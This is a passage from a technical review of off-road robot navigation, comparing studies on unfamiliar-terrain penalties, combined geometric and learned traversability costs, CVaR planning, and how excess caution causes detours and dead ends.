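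Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments*, measured in simulation how avoiding unfamiliar ground affects navigation. They drove a Husky robot through a forest for ten minutes and trained a network to predict traction. They modelled which of the network's internal features were common in the training data, and treated ground with uncommon features as unfamiliar. The test used data from a second forest and two difficult pairs of starting points and goals, with ten runs per pair for each setting. Avoiding unfamiliar ground raised the success rate by up to 30 per cent but made trips longer.

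A large penalty and an assumption of zero traction gave similar success rates, but trips were faster with the penalty. The "true" traction came from a second network trained on data from the test forest, so errors in that network could affect the results. Cai and colleagues didn't test the method on a real robot.

In *Watch Your STEPP*, Ægidius, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues (2025) use unfamiliarity as the entire cost. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct image features of ground that people had walked on. Ground that it reconstructs badly gets a high cost, so the method needs no examples of danger. On 500 hand-labelled forest images, accuracy was 80.3 per cent after training on forest walks and 43.8 per cent after training in an indoor laboratory. These figures count false positives and false negatives together. The design should make false positives more common on new terrain,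 but the network could also reconstruct a hazard well and give it a low cost.

### Adding the shape of the ground

A learned cost can distinguish tall grass from a solid obstacle, which a cost based only on shape can't do. But a laser scanner can detect a wall even if no wall appears in the training data. Dashora and colleagues therefore add the two costs, with a weight of 0.75 on the geometric cost and 0.25 on the learned one. The combination's success rate was over 80 per cent higher than the next-best method's in the environment with new obstacles, and just over 10 per cent higher in the environment that supplied the training data.

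Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit for a trained policy. In a simulated scene with new kinds of obstacle, a policy that used both depth and colour images had 93 per cent fewer collisions than one that used colour alone.

The way a system combines geometric and learned costs affects how well it navigates. A new wall and a patch of tall grass may both have a high geometric cost and a low learned cost, and if their scores match, a weighted sum can't distinguish them. Jia and colleagues tried averaging the two cost maps in a simulated field with a rock hidden in tall grass. The robot reached the goal in all three runs, but it took 35.6 seconds on average and jolted severely. TRAIL took 12.0 seconds with much smaller jolts. It first finds a path using the shape of the ground, then adjusts the path and speed using predicted bumpiness. TRAIL also has a different planner, so we can't credit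 its 13 successes on the real robot to the combined costs alone.

On a longer real-world route of about 370 metres, TRAIL needed eight interventions. Five were for wheels slipping on wet ground and two for small trees that its sensors missed. The other was needed because the path optimiser smoothed out tight turns between trees.

### Detours and dead ends

All these forms of caution can make a robot avoid harmless ground. Suppose one unfamiliar route has a true cost of 5, while the familiar path still has a cost of 8. With the earlier estimation error, the planner takes the unfamiliar route 93 per cent of the time without a penalty and 31 per cent with a penalty of 4.

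The cost map in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* was too cautious where grass meets brush, which made routes modestly longer. Its training data contained no explicit examples of ground that was unusual but passable. On the Scout Mini, the system that judged the ground by its shape failed all nine trials in places with tall vegetation, even though it used CVaR. In simulation, this system swung back and forth without reaching the goal when risk was given more weight, and drove straight over a rock when risk was given less.

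More caution doesn't always make success more likely. In a simulation by Cai and colleagues, vegetation that sometimes slowed the robot sharply covered 70 per cent of the central area. One of their CVaR planners became slower and less successful as they made it more cautious. Another's success rate stopped improving with more caution because the planner assumed such poor traction that its predicted paths became short, and it got stuck in dead ends. A separate penalty on vegetation achieved a higher success rate, but it required someone to know that vegetation was the problem.

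Triest and colleagues' system adjusts its caution as the vehicle drives, gradually raising it at high speed and lowering it at low speed. Lowering the caution can free a vehicle that has stopped in front of harmless grass. But if the vehicle has stopped because of a real hazard it has never encountered, the same rule gradually lowers the predicted cost of driving into that hazard.
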